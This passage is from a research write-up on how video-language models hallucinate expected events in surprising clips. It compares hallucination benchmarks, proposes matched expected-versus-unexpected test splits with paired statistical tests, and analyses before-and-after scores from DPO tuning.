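Each model's rate of correct descriptions was 39 to 48 points higher for the common events than for the rare events in Entire. The original instructions are stricter for Misleading, so they should have narrowed this gap if the judge followed them. The gap is better evidence of a real difference between expected and unexpected events than the yes-or-no scores, but the comparison is not matched. The rare videos may also be harder to follow, for example because they contain faster movements that fall between the sampled frames.

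### From the 2024 scores to newer models

In the original 2024 results, the closed models were far ahead of the open ones. The table sets some of those yes-or-no scores beside the scores that Liu and colleagues measured in 2026, all without any method to reduce hallucination:

| Model | Scores from | Entire | Mix | Misleading | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoChatGPT | 2024 | 14.91% | 56.99% | 21.57% | 36.43% |
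| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 2024 | 49.12% | 70.47% | 71.57% | 64.79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 61.40% | 83.42% | 96.08% | 80.44% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 83.33% | 92.75% | 100.00% | 91.93% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 2026 | 54.39% | 35.75% | 87.25% | 53.79% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 2026 | 40.35% | 47.67% | 82.35% | 54.28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2026 | 64.04% | 60.10% | 88.24% | 68.22% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 2026 | 65.79% | 49.74% | 97.06% | 66.01% |
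| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2026 | 62.28% | 65.28% | 96.08% | 72.13% |

The newer open models reject false events in ordinary videos well but are much weaker on rare events. Qwen3-VL-8B scored almost 34 points lower on Entire than on Misleading. InternVL3.5-14B did worse than a coin flip on both Entire and Mix, and it scored 14 points lower on Entire than the smaller InternVL3.5-8B.

These models have only 4 to 14 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026. GPT-4o had already answered every Misleading question correctly in 2024. When a model gets every question right, the category can still show whether tuning makes it worse on ordinary videos, but it can't show improvement.

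Scores for the same model also vary a lot between papers. GPT-4o's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions for Entire was 83.33% in the original results and 65.8% in *Tarsier2*. *VADER* (Xing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 65.00% overall for the untuned Qwen3-VL-8B, about 7 points below the figure from Liu and colleagues. These differences are as large as many of the gains researchers hope to detect, so a fair comparison needs to test the untuned and tuned models under the same conditions.

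Some of the variation comes from what the overall score includes. Cai and colleagues combine the yes-or-no answers with the descriptions and use a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the judge. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 49.23% on this combined measure, compared with 68.22% when Liu and colleagues count only yes-or-no answers.

Some models score higher with more frames. LLaVA-NeXT-Video scored 57.21% overall with 8 frames and 60.39% with 16 in Liu and colleagues' tests, and Zhang and colleagues got 64.79% with 32. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed between 65.5% and 68.7% with 4 to 20 frames, so a lack of frames is probably not the main cause of its errors on these short clips.

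### Are common events a distraction?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that most models do worse on videos that mix common and rare events, because the common events distract them. But their results depend heavily on the format. 9 of the 11 models described Mix videos less accurately than Entire videos, while all 11 did better on Mix videos in the yes-or-no questions. The hint in the question about something unexpected may explain part of the reversal.

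The later description scores are also inconclusive. GPT-4o originally scored 58.72% on Entire and 41.97% on Mix, but *Tarsier2* reports its scores as 34.9% and 54.9%, which puts Mix above Entire.

Liu and colleagues found a different reason a model might miss a brief, rare event. In several models, attention concentrates on one or two positions in the frame sequence, largely regardless of what the frames show. In Video-LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT-Video, it stayed on the same position even when the researchers replaced that frame with a black one. If a woman falls off her board in a frame that receives little attention, the model may report calm paddling partly because it barely used that frame.

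With the attention spread more evenly, Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 65.28% to 72.54% on Mix, which is 14 more correct answers. It gained one more correct answer on Entire and none on Misleading. We would expect this if some of its Mix errors came from neglected frames. A low score on rare events therefore does not by itself measure how strong a model's prior is.

### HAVEN and conflicts with prior knowledge

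HAVEN makes the conflict with prior knowledge an explicit label. Gao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Hallucination of Large Multimodal Models in Video Understanding*, wrote 6,497 questions and sorted them by the likely cause of an error:

- **Conflict with prior:** the video contradicts what the model learned in training.
- **In-context conflict:** the question does not fit the video or the answer options, so the model should say that there is no answer.
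- **Capability deficiency:** the task is hard for most models for another reason, such as having to count cars.

They also labelled each question as about an object, a scene or an event. About 71% of the questions involve a conflict with prior knowledge, and 1,763 of those are about events, far more than EventHallusion has.

HAVEN's surprises may be milder, though. Apart from 260 YouTube clips, its videos come from three public datasets, including ActivityNet, which Zhang and colleagues avoided because its events are so ordinary. Many of HAVEN's conflicts probably come from the details a question picks out, and relatively few from extraordinary events.

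HAVEN controls for a model's bias toward one answer better than EventHallusion does. Each yes-or-no question has two versions, one with "Yes" as the correct answer and one with "No", so a model that always says "No" gains nothing overall. Each multiple-choice question has three versions, with the correct option in different places. Gao and colleagues also report how often a model answers the versions inconsistently. On the yes-or-no questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so for 48.50% of pairs and GPT-4o-mini for 34.08%.

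Conflict with prior knowledge was not always the hardest category. These are the scores for questions about events, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

| Model | Conflict with prior | In-context conflict | Capability deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley-Eagle-7B | 63.52% | 15.10% | 47.43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.25% | 8.66% | 34.61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.79% | 62.13% | 60.26% |

The two open models did worst when the right response was to say there was no answer. GPT-4o-mini did worst when the video contradicted its prior knowledge, but the margin was modest and only 78 of the event questions test a capability deficiency.

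None of HAVEN's three categories is a control set of events that agree with the prior. Even a perfect score on in-context conflicts would not show how well a model recognises an ordinary bicycle ride. HAVEN can show whether tuning helps when the video contradicts the prior, but it needs a separate set of expected events to show whether tuning helps more on ordinary videos.

### Generated and edited videos

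Surprising events can also be created. VideoHallu (2025) consists of synthetic videos that break physics or common sense. According to Huang and colleagues' survey of hallucination, it tests whether a model infers an action from the objects alone when the movement in the video does not support it. For example, a video might show a bicycle whose rider never moves.

Generated videos can show events that nobody could film, and their makers can decide exactly what goes wrong. But the footage itself may be unfamiliar. If a model fails on a generated clip of an impossible event, the cause could be the event or the odd textures and movements that video generators produce. To separate these causes, researchers would also need generated videos of normal events. Tong and colleagues, for example, tested models on both normal and impossible videos.

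REVEAL, the set of stress tests by Sethuraman and colleagues, alters existing videos and includes blank, unrelated, rearranged and reversed ones. On the first three types, most of the models' errors matched the usual procedure.

The original version of an altered video is a natural control because it shows the same people and objects in the same place. But reversing a video doesn't always produce a sensible event. Zhang and colleagues raised this objection to HallusionBench, an earlier test that plays videos backwards and asks whether the original event still happens. A reversed clip of someone sitting down looks like someone standing up, which is ordinary, but a reversed clip in which a candle rebuilds itself is surprising. Researchers therefore can't use the type of alteration as a label for how unexpected the result is.

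NOAH (2025) inserts a clip into a longer video and varies how similar the clip is to its surroundings. This tests whether a model reports the inserted event or invents one that fits the surrounding story. For example, if a video of someone cooking briefly cuts to a person repairing a bicycle, a model that relies on the story may leave out the repair or describe another cooking step. NOAH has more than 60,000 samples from around 9,000 edited videos, according to the survey by Huang and colleagues.

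Graded similarity is useful because it replaces the single label "rare" with several levels. But the inserted event may be ordinary on its own and unexpected only because of what comes before and after it. NOAH therefore tests a prior about how a story continues more than one about what people usually do with objects such as bicycles. An abrupt cut may also give a model a cue that something has changed, a cue that is missing when a woman falls off a paddle board in a continuous shot.

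Models can also fail on combined events by attaching an event to the wrong subject. *Pop-Up Distractions* calls this error event mixing. Across the tested conditions, Qwen3-VL-8B hallucinated at rates of up to 36.67%, while the highest rate for people was 10%. The paper found that event mixing accounted for significantly more hallucination than a habit of answering "Yes". A wrong answer about a video with an inserted clip may therefore reflect confusion about who did what, with little influence from a prior.

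In some settings the prior may favour the dramatic event. Huang and colleagues describe RoadSocial (2025), a driving-video test in which the road scene or the question may lead models to report collisions or traffic violations that never happened. An accident may be the expected outcome in a collection of online road clips, even though a quiet drive is ordinary to most people. Reporting an accident that never happened is the same error as the false fire alarm in Houston, and a test that contains only rare events could not detect it.

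### Actions that stop halfway

MHBench (2025) focuses on movement, comparing an original action with its opposite and with an incomplete version. For example, the original might show a girl getting on a bicycle, the opposite a girl getting off, and the incomplete version a girl who lifts her leg over the frame but doesn't get on. The objects barely differ, so a model has to follow the motion to tell the three apart.

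This design is attractive because the three versions serve as controls for one another. However, it doesn't guarantee that any of them is surprising, since getting off a bicycle is as normal as getting on. The incomplete action is the most useful version here because its first few frames suggest an ending that never comes.

Newer models can still do very badly on questions about motion. *MoHallBench* (2026) groups questions into pairs. In one part of the test, pair accuracy was 2.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 0.1% for Molmo2-8B and 0.3% for InternVL3-8B. InternVL3-8B scored 99.9% on one set of questions and 0.8% on the paired set. A model could get such scores by giving nearly the same answer every time, and the average of the two sets, about 50%, would hide this. Qwen3-VL-8B did better in two other parts, with pair accuracies of 25.9% and 23.6%.

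*VERHallu* (2026) tests relations between events rather than single events. It uses counterintuitive videos to test whether models can work out which event caused another, which came first, and which was part of a larger one. A model could recognise a fall and a loose wheel and still reverse cause and effect, so recognising events and relating them need separate scores.

### How the tests compare

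The table lists what each test provides for scoring expected and unexpected events separately. EventHallusion's categories have their own rows because they measure different things.

| Test | Footage | What is unexpected | Possible control | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EventHallusion, Entire | Natural | Rare but possible event | Misleading videos, unmatched | Yes or no, description |
| EventHallusion, Mix | Natural | Rare event among common ones | Misleading videos, unmatched | Yes or no, description |
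| EventHallusion, Misleading | Natural | Nothing in the video, but the question names a false event | Approximate control for the rows above | Yes or no, sometimes description |
| HAVEN | Natural | Conflict with prior knowledge | Balanced versions of each question, but no set of expected events | Yes or no, multiple choice, short answer |
| VideoHallu | Synthetic | Breaks physics or common sense | None built into the surprising clips | Questions |
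| REVEAL | Natural, then altered | Unusual order, sometimes impossible | The unaltered video | Mainly questions with fixed options |
| NOAH | Natural, then edited | Event that does not fit the surrounding video | The video without the inserted clip | Captions and questions |
| MHBench | Videos of actions | Opposite or unfinished action, not always rare | The original action | Questions |

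## How can a fair split be built?

A study of what tuning changes needs a label for how expected each event is, an ordinary video to match each surprising one, and equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers. No existing test has all three. Researchers should settle them before training any model.

### Labelling how expected an event is

People can rate how expected an event is. EventHallusion requires three annotators to agree unanimously, which sorts events only into rare and not rare, whereas a rating keeps the degrees in between. Raters could look at a frame from just before the event, read several possible continuations and rate how likely each one is. They should not know which continuation the video shows, because an event often seems more predictable once we know it happened.

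Raters should also mark whether each event is possible, because likelihood ratings can miss distinctions at the low end. In *Shades of Zero* (2025), people rated both impossible and nonsensical events near zero, although they could tell the two apart when asked to sort them.

Counting how often an event appears in a large collection of text or captions takes less effort and is closer to how a model acquires its prior. But people tend not to write about the obvious. *A Dataset for Physical and Abstract Plausibility and Sources of Human Disagreement* (2024) notes that texts are much more likely to mention a person dying than a person breathing. This reporting bias weakens the link between counts and expectations. According to *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), probabilities from a large web corpus had a rank correlation of only 0.6 with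 human plausibility ratings, even for common word pairs. Video collections probably have a similar bias, since people are more likely to upload a fall from a paddle board than an uneventful trip.

The remaining option is to measure the model's expectation. The probability that a language model gives to a sentence describing the event measures this poorly. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested five models released between 2018 and 2023 on pairs of sentences. On average, the models gave a higher probability to a possible event ("The teacher bought the laptop") than to an impossible one ("The laptop bought the teacher") in 96% of pairs. They gave a higher probability to a likely event than to an unlikely one in only 78%, while people favored the likely event in 95%. Sentence probability depends heavily on how common the individual words are. *Is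 This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) later found that the internal activations of models with at least 2 billion parameters separate probable, improbable and impossible events more reliably than sentence probability does.

It is better to give the model the actual test question and answer options, without the video, and record the probability of each option. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Seeing is Believing* for a test of 4,500 images of rare but real scenes. They measured each model's prior separately because any two models gave the same answer less than 80% of the time without the image. The prior of one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, was that dolphins are pink, so a picture of a pink dolphin would not test whether that model can overcome its prior.

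A text-only label misses expectations that come from the picture, such as expecting someone to ride a bicycle that is in view. A single frame can show the bicycle, but it can also reveal the event. *VideoKR* (2026) gives each model one random frame and counts a question as solvable if the model answers it correctly in three separate trials. A random frame of a sheep on a skateboard already shows the surprise, so the frame used for labelling should come from before the event or from a part that the surprising and ordinary versions share. The three-trial rule also suits multiple choice better than yes-or-no questions, because random guessing would pass one in 64 four-option questions but one in eight yes-or-no questions.

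These labels will sometimes conflict. When a camera reported cats as raccoons, the cats were ordinary to their owner but apparently unlikely under the model's prior. The untuned model's answer is the most direct label for testing whether tuning overcomes that prior, while human ratings matter more to someone who relies on the camera. A sensible main set contains the items on which the two labels agree, with the conflicting items scored separately.

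### Fixing the label before tuning

Tuning can change what a model expects, so a split based on its expectations may change too. Ma and colleagues counted the unusual images for which Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly without seeing the image. The count was 147 before tuning, 209 after noise-aware preference optimisation (the method of Zhang, Tang and colleagues), and 385 after training that penalises the answers a model gives to an empty image. The differences between these counts are net changes, so a larger number of items may have switched. If researchers label the items separately for each version of the model, the scores before and after tuning cover different sets of items.

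The label also should not depend on whether the untuned model answers correctly with the full video. Some of its errors are due to chance, so accuracy on those items would tend to rise on a second test even if tuning had done nothing. The video-free answers are noisy too. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) put the answer options in eight different orders, and Qwen3-VL-8B changed its answer on 37% of items in the median benchmark. Researchers can reduce this noise by averaging the probabilities over several orders and phrasings.

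For four options, Ma and colleagues treat a highest probability below 65% as too weak to count as a real expectation. The same cut-off could define the split:

- **Prior-consistent:** the true answer gets at least 65%.
- **Prior-violating:** one particular wrong answer gets at least 65%.
- **Unclear:** no answer reaches 65%.

Yes-or-no questions need a higher cut-off, perhaps 80%, because 65% is not far above an even split.

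Test makers often use video-free answers differently, deleting every question that a model can answer without the video. Song and colleagues screened 112 video benchmarks in roughly this way and removed 76% of the distinct questions. This filtering makes sense for testing whether models use the video at all, but here it would delete much of the prior-consistent half, because items are placed in that half for being answerable from the prior.

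### Matching the halves with DualityVidQA-Test

A model may do worse on surprising videos because they are darker, faster or longer. The most direct way to rule this out is to make the expected and surprising videos from the same footage. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Taming Hallucinations* for DualityVidQA-Test, which contains 600 pairs of an original and an edited video. Both videos in a pair have the same question and answer options but different correct answers.

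The researchers edited videos from two public collections in three ways:

- **Visual anomalies:** ordinary image-processing software changes the colour, contrast or sharpness of the whole frame, a region or one object.
- **Semantic anomalies:** a multimodal model picks an object and a video editor makes it disappear, appear or turn into something else. Several models then vote on whether the edit worked.
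- **Common-sense anomalies:** a multimodal model proposes a violation, such as an impossible movement, and an image editor applies it to a frame. After other models have checked the result, a video editor generates the frames between the original image and the edited one.

For the test, the researchers sampled about 2,000 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, and three annotators and three expert reviewers cut the set to 600. The researchers then grouped the pairs into four categories:

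| Category | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Counter physical (breaks the laws of physics) | 221 |
| Object or scene deformation | 187 |
| Causal reversal | 158 |
| Attribute change | 33 |

The published counts add up to 599. Attribute change is too small for firm conclusions, since one pair moves its score by 3 points.

The design closely matches scene and question wording. Visibility is probably also good, because most clips in the dataset last 2 to 6 seconds and the test supplies 16 frames, so even a six-second clip has a frame about every 0.4 seconds.

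Editing a clip, like reversing it, does not by itself make the event surprising. In one example from the question writer's instructions, a man puts a cake on a table and lights the candles, but in the edited version he leaves them unlit. The question works for both versions, but leaving the candles unlit is hardly surprising. Changes in colour or contrast may not alter the event at all. Each video therefore still needs its own expectedness label, and a pair belongs in the split only if the original is expected and the edited version is not.

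### Editing artefacts

In DualityVidQA-Test, every altered event comes from an edited video and every original event from an untouched one. If the editor leaves a flicker or a blurred edge, a model could learn to choose the strange option whenever it detects one. Its accuracy on surprising events would then improve even if it understood the events no better.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes a useful control for editing artefacts in still images. The researchers prompted an image editor to reproduce 500 images without changing their content, and compared the effect with that of removing an object. In one of two prompt formats, reproduction alone shifted Qwen3.5-9B's answer probabilities by 0.035 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing an object shifted them by 0.061 more (95% interval 0.042 to 0.081). Artefacts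 therefore did not explain the whole effect of removal, but reproduction alone caused a shift more than a third as large.

A video split could use the same control by running the original clip through the editor without changing the event and placing the result in the prior-consistent half. Researchers could also turn unexpected events into ordinary ones, for example by taking real footage of a girl sitting on a stationary bicycle and making the wheels turn and the background move. If half the edits produce ordinary events, signs of editing no longer reveal which answer is correct.

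Splicing real clips together avoids generated frames but causes other problems. *NOAH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested some models on both the combined videos and the inserted clip alone. Video-LLaVA's accuracy in judging whether an event was present fell from 67.8% for the clip alone to 58.3% for the combined video. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's preference for a coherent story. But the model received eight frames of the clip alone and only one in the combined video, which could explain part or all of the drop. A fairer comparison would insert the same clip into one video where it fits and another where it does not, and give the model the same number of frames of the clip in both.

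Cutting footage can also create a surprise. Sethuraman and colleagues remove a meaningful step from a video and present the rest as complete, to test whether a model reports the missing step anyway. The matching ordinary version should omit an equally long segment with no important action, so that both versions have a cut and the same duration.

The split should still include unedited footage, because most surprising videos from users are real. Researchers can match each surprising clip with an ordinary one that has the same main objects, a similar camera position and about the same length. To check visibility, they can show people the exact frames the model receives and drop items that people cannot answer.

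If matched clips can't share a question, the wording needs a separate check. *RevisitQA* (2026) labels questions by whether they have an answer or are still uncertain. It compared option lengths and word overlap across the two labels, then trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the words alone. In an expectedness split, such a classifier should not be able to predict which half a question comes from. The wording also should not hint at a surprise, as "What is unusual about this rose?" does.

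### Crossing expectedness with "Yes" and "No"

Two videos and two questions are enough to separate a prior from a habit of giving one answer:

| Video | Is the girl riding? | Is the bicycle standing still? |
|---|---|---|
| She rides (expected) | Yes | No |
| She sits without riding (unexpected) | No | Yes |

A model that always answers "No" or always answers "Yes" scores 50% in both halves. A model that always follows its prior scores 100% on the ride and 0% on the stationary bicycle, and one that always goes against its prior scores the reverse. Each of these behaviors produces a different pattern of scores across the four cells, so researchers should report the score for each cell as well as for each half.

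Free description is also necessary, because a question hints at what to look for. *FADE* reports results on the DualityVidQA-Test videos in three formats. GPT-5.6 got both videos in a pair right 84.0% of the time with answer options, 40.4% with the question alone and 25.8% when it only had to describe the videos. Answers without options are also harder to produce and grade, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of the hint. Still, the results show that success with answer options is a poor guide to whether a model will mention a surprising event unprompted.

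The judge should apply the same rules to both halves, without information about whether a description comes from the tuned model. It should also separate descriptions that report the usual event from those that mention neither event. If a model describes "a girl with a bicycle" after tuning, it no longer claims that she is riding, but it still hasn't reported that she is sitting still.

### Accuracy, pair accuracy and the difference in gains

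Let $A_V$ be the share of prior-violating items that a model answers correctly, and $A_C$ the share of prior-consistent items. The difference in gains is

$$
G = \bigl(A_V^{\text{after}} - A_V^{\text{before}}\bigr) - \bigl(A_C^{\text{after}} - A_C^{\text{before}}\bigr)
$$

A positive $G$ means that the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, was larger on surprising events than on ordinary ones. This can happen even if accuracy on surprising events stays the same and accuracy on ordinary ones falls, so the two gains should always appear beside $G$.

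Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model answers the same question correctly for both videos. Since the correct answers differ, a model that ignores the video and always gives the same answer scores zero. According to *FADE*, InternVL3.5-8B answered correctly for 39.1% of the original videos and 77.3% of the edited ones, but for both videos in only 18.9% of pairs. The lowest pair accuracy possible with those two scores is 16.4%, so its 77.3% on edited videos is weak evidence that it distinguished them from the originals.

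Here is an invented example with 100 matched pairs:

| Invented results | Before | After | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected events | 95% | 98% | 3 points | 60% |
| Unexpected events | 50% | 60% | 10 points | 20% |
| Both videos in a pair | 48% | 59% | 11 points | 21% |

Tuning raised accuracy on unexpected events by 7 points more than on expected events. But accuracy on expected events could rise by at most 5 points, and tuning removed a larger share of the errors there. Because of this ceiling effect, which kind of event benefits more depends on whether we measure points gained or the share of errors removed.

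The same thing could easily happen on DualityVidQA-Test. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 91.7% on the original videos and 59.9% on the edited ones. If tuning removed half the errors on each, the gains would be about 4 and 20 points, and $G$ would be about 16. Harder questions about ordinary events would leave more room for improvement on that half. Researchers should choose these questions with a different model or in a pilot study, so that they don't select items that the untuned model got wrong by chance. If one half still gains more points while the other loses a larger share of its errors, the results don't support a claim that tuning favours either half.

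### Paired tests and sample size

Suppose each half has 110 independent items, about as many as EventHallusion has yes-or-no questions in Entire. If accuracy $p$ is near 50%, the standard error of one score, which is its typical random error, is

$$
\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{110}} \approx 0.048
$$

Each score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The difference in gains combines four such scores. If all four were independent, its standard error would be twice as large, or 9.5 points, and a 95% interval would extend almost 19 points either way. Even a fairly large difference between the halves could be due to chance.

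The four scores are not independent, because the tuned and untuned models answer the same items. A hard item is usually hard for both. Let $f$ be the share of items that tuning fixes and $b$ the share that it breaks. The gain in one half is $f - b$, and its standard error is

$$
\sqrt{\frac{f + b - (f-b)^2}{n}}
$$

Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, add no noise to the gain. The table applies this formula to both halves, with 110 items in each and no net gain:

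| Share of items fixed or broken in each half | Standard error of the difference in gains |
|---|---|
| 50%, as with independent answers | 9.5 points |
| 20% | 6.0 points |
| 10% | 4.3 points |

A paired test, such as the exact version of McNemar's test, compares the number of items that tuning fixed with the number it broke. In the invented example, a 10-point gain on unexpected events could come from 15 fixed and 5 broken items. If tuning had no real effect, each changed item would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. With 30 fixed and 20 broken items, the gain is still 10 points, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 20% of the time. Researchers can run this test only if they keep the answer to every item.

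Showing that the gains differ requires a test of $G$ itself. A significant gain in one half and a non-significant gain in the other would not be enough. In the invented example, if tuning also fixed 4 expected items and broke 1, the standard error of $G$ would be about 4.9 points, treating the halves as independent. The 95% interval around the 7-point difference would run from roughly −3 to 17 points, which includes zero, so the difference would not be convincing.

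With matched videos, researchers can also calculate the gain on the unexpected video minus the gain on the expected one for each set of two videos and two questions. They then randomly flip the sign of each set's difference, thousands of times, and count how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. This test assumes that, without a true difference, positive and negative results of the same size are equally likely. Matching often reduces random error, but it can also increase it, for example when tuning makes a model switch from one answer to the other on both videos, so that one item improves while its partner gets worse.

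Detecting a true 10-point difference 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance threshold takes about 310 items per half if 20% of answers change. A 5-point difference takes about 1,250. These numbers assume independent items, but many tests contain near-copies. Song and colleagues found that near-duplicate questions make up at least half the items in 63 of the 115 video benchmarks they audited. In the median benchmark, a sample of 200 items had as much variety as 32 distinct items. That figure measures variety, so it cannot simply replace $n$ in the formulas above. Researchers should instead treat all questions about the same source video as one unit when they calculate the random error.

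### Training overlap and supervised fine-tuning

A tuned model may do better on a test because its training data included the same footage. Song and colleagues found that a tenth of the items in their audit use videos that also appear in another benchmark. The overlap is probably larger for ordinary events, since public datasets contain more of them, so tuning could appear to help more on the prior-consistent half.

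Researchers should compare the test videos with the tuning data frame by frame and remove matches from both halves of the test. An edited clip counts as a match if its original was in the tuning data. Even if the source videos don't overlap, a model tuned on DualityVidQA's training videos has trained on the output of the same editing tools that made the test, so it also needs a test on unedited footage.

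Even without overlap, preference tuning gives a model new videos and correct answers as well as comparisons between answers. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce correct answers, shows how much the new material helps without the comparisons. In the experiments of Huang, Wen and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning alone raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's pair accuracy on DualityVidQA-Test from 52.8% to 58.7%. A fair comparison would train two identical copies of a model, one with supervised fine-tuning and the other with DPO, using the same videos, questions and preferred answers for the same number of steps. The difference between their values of $G$ would then estimate what the comparisons added.

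Another copy could go through DPO with the videos shuffled among the preference pairs. The questions and answers would stay the same, but the videos would no longer support the preferred answers. Any gain that remains must come from the text or from general effects of training, such as a new habit of answering "No". Each version should be trained several times with different random seeds, because the standard errors above account for the choice of test items but not for variation between training runs.

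## What happened to each category of event after DPO?

No published study appears to have used a split as strict as the one above. The most direct evidence is a table in VistaDPO (Huang et al.) that gives separate EventHallusion scores for Entire, Mix and Misleading, for two models before and after preference tuning. Accuracy on the rare events in Entire rose in every comparison, but accuracy on the Misleading questions usually rose more.

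### Yes-or-no accuracy in each category

The two models, Video-LLaVA and PLLaVA, each have about 7 billion parameters and use the language model Vicuna, but they encode video differently. Huang and colleagues trained each for three passes over their roughly 7,200 items, with $\beta = 0.1$. Their table also includes versions tuned with Hound-DPO, their name for the LLaVA-Hound-DPO recipe, which uses only text preferences.

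| Model | Entire | Mix | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA, untuned | 30.7% | 57.5% | 41.2% |
| Video-LLaVA, Hound-DPO | 35.9% | 15.5% | 63.7% |
| Video-LLaVA, VistaDPO | 50.9% | 62.2% | 95.1% |
| PLLaVA, untuned | 45.6% | 58.5% | 81.4% |
| PLLaVA, Hound-DPO | 47.4% | 24.9% | 83.3% |
| PLLaVA, VistaDPO | 55.3% | 62.2% | 97.1% |

With VistaDPO, Video-LLaVA gave 23 more correct answers on Entire, 9 more on Mix and 55 more on Misleading. For PLLaVA, the increases were 11, 7 and 16. Both models gained least on Mix, and because it is the largest category, with 193 questions, its gains are also the smallest in percentage points.

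After Hound-DPO, by contrast, Video-LLaVA gained 6 correct answers on Entire but lost 81 on Mix, while PLLaVA gained 2 and lost 65. Every Mix video contains a rare event, so the small gains on Entire don't show that Hound-DPO helped with surprising events in general.

### Rare events compared with the control

Misleading is the only control available here, and it is imperfect because the correct answer is always "No". The next table shows the gain on Entire (the prior-violating half) minus the gain on Misleading (the prior-consistent half), so a negative number means Misleading gained more.

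| Comparison | Gain on Entire | Gain on Misleading | Difference in gains | Entire errors removed | Misleading errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA, Hound-DPO | 5 points | 23 points | −17 points | 8% | 38% |
| Video-LLaVA, VistaDPO | 20 points | 54 points | −34 points | 29% | 92% |
| PLLaVA, Hound-DPO | 2 points | 2 points | about 0 | 3% | 11% |
| PLLaVA, VistaDPO | 10 points | 16 points | −6 points | 18% | 84% |

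PLLaVA had little room to improve on Misleading, which complicates the comparison. The untuned model answered 83 of the 102 questions correctly, so it could gain at most 19 more, and it gained 16 after tuning with VistaDPO. With harder questions about ordinary events, the gap between the two gains might have been wider than 6 points. The share of errors removed avoids this limit, but it is based on only 19 original errors.

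Huang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but the totals limit how large the random error from the choice of test questions can be. For Video-LLaVA with VistaDPO, this error is largest if tuning fixed and broke as many answers as the totals allow. Even then, the 95% interval for the difference in gains would run from about −54 to −14 points, treating the questions as independent. For PLLaVA, the error is smallest if VistaDPO broke no answers, and even then the interval would run from about −15 to 3 points. The larger gain on Misleading is therefore clear for Video-LLaVA but could be due to chance for PLLaVA.

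By the same reasoning, Video-LLaVA's gain of 23 correct answers on Entire alone would be significant at the 5% level however many answers changed in each direction. PLLaVA's gain of 11 would be significant only if tuning made no more than 7 previously correct answers wrong. Checking this would require PLLaVA's answers to individual questions before and after tuning.

After VistaDPO, the two models rejected nearly all the false events in ordinary videos but still got 45% to 49% of the Entire questions wrong. A habit of answering "No" would not explain this, because it would give high scores on Entire as well as on Misleading. Either the models still assume the usual event happened when they see a rare scene, or they cannot follow what happens in those clips.

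Video-LLaVA can also reach this level on Entire without preference tuning. The training-free method that spreads attention more evenly over the frames brought it to 52.63%, slightly above VistaDPO's 50.9%, but lowered its score on Mix. So the improvement on rare events is not evidence that such gains require preference tuning.

### Most descriptions still miss the rare event

After VistaDPO, both models answered more than half of the yes-or-no questions on Entire correctly, but they did much worse when they had to describe the videos. Video-LLaVA described the rare event correctly in 14.9% of Entire videos, up from 8.3%, and PLLaVA in 23.6%, up from 16.5%. With Hound-DPO, the figures were 9.8% and 19.3%.

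Scores on Mix rose after tuning but stayed below those in the other category. Video-LLaVA rose from 7.3% to 9.3% with Hound-DPO and to 10.4% with VistaDPO, while PLLaVA rose from 3.1% to 4.1% and 6.2%, respectively. Huang and colleagues' table shows small increases with Hound-DPO for both models in both categories, although they write that it made descriptions less accurate.

We cannot compute a difference in gains for descriptions, because Huang and colleagues give no description scores for Misleading. An earlier version of the EventHallusion paper by Zhang and colleagues reports these scores for the untuned models. Video-LLaVA described 46.32% of the common events correctly, and PLLaVA 51.58%. Both had plenty of room to improve on common events, so the comparison would have been useful.

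Neither 14.9% nor 23.6% corresponds to a whole number of correct descriptions out of the 109 Entire videos. The tuned models may have described a slightly different set of videos, or the percentages may contain minor errors.

### Uncertain starting points

Huang and colleagues' untuned scores for Video-LLaVA and PLLaVA match those in the current EventHallusion paper to within 0.1 points in every category. This suggests that they took the scores from Zhang and colleagues' work rather than rerunning the untuned models. If so, the tuned and untuned models may have received different numbers of frames or slightly different prompts, which could account for part of the measured gain.

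Published scores for Mix are especially inconsistent. VideoChat2, another open model, scores 12.4% on Mix in the VistaDPO table and 47.67% in the current EventHallusion paper, a gap of 68 answers, though its scores on Entire and Misleading agree. According to the earlier version of the EventHallusion paper, VideoChat2 began 83.13% of its answers with "Yes" or "No", so 69 answers did not. The gap could arise if those answers were scored differently in the two papers, but this is a guess based on the similar counts.

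In the earlier version, Video-LLaVA also scores 67.36% on Mix and PLLaVA 68.91%, about 10 points above their current scores. All eight open models that appear in both versions have the same yes-or-no scores on Entire and Misleading, and only their Mix scores differ, so Zhang and colleagues probably changed the Mix questions or how they scored them. This difference in scores is larger than VistaDPO's gains on Mix, which are under 5 points. If the tuned models had answered the earlier version, their 62.2% would be a loss of 5 to 7 points, not a gain.

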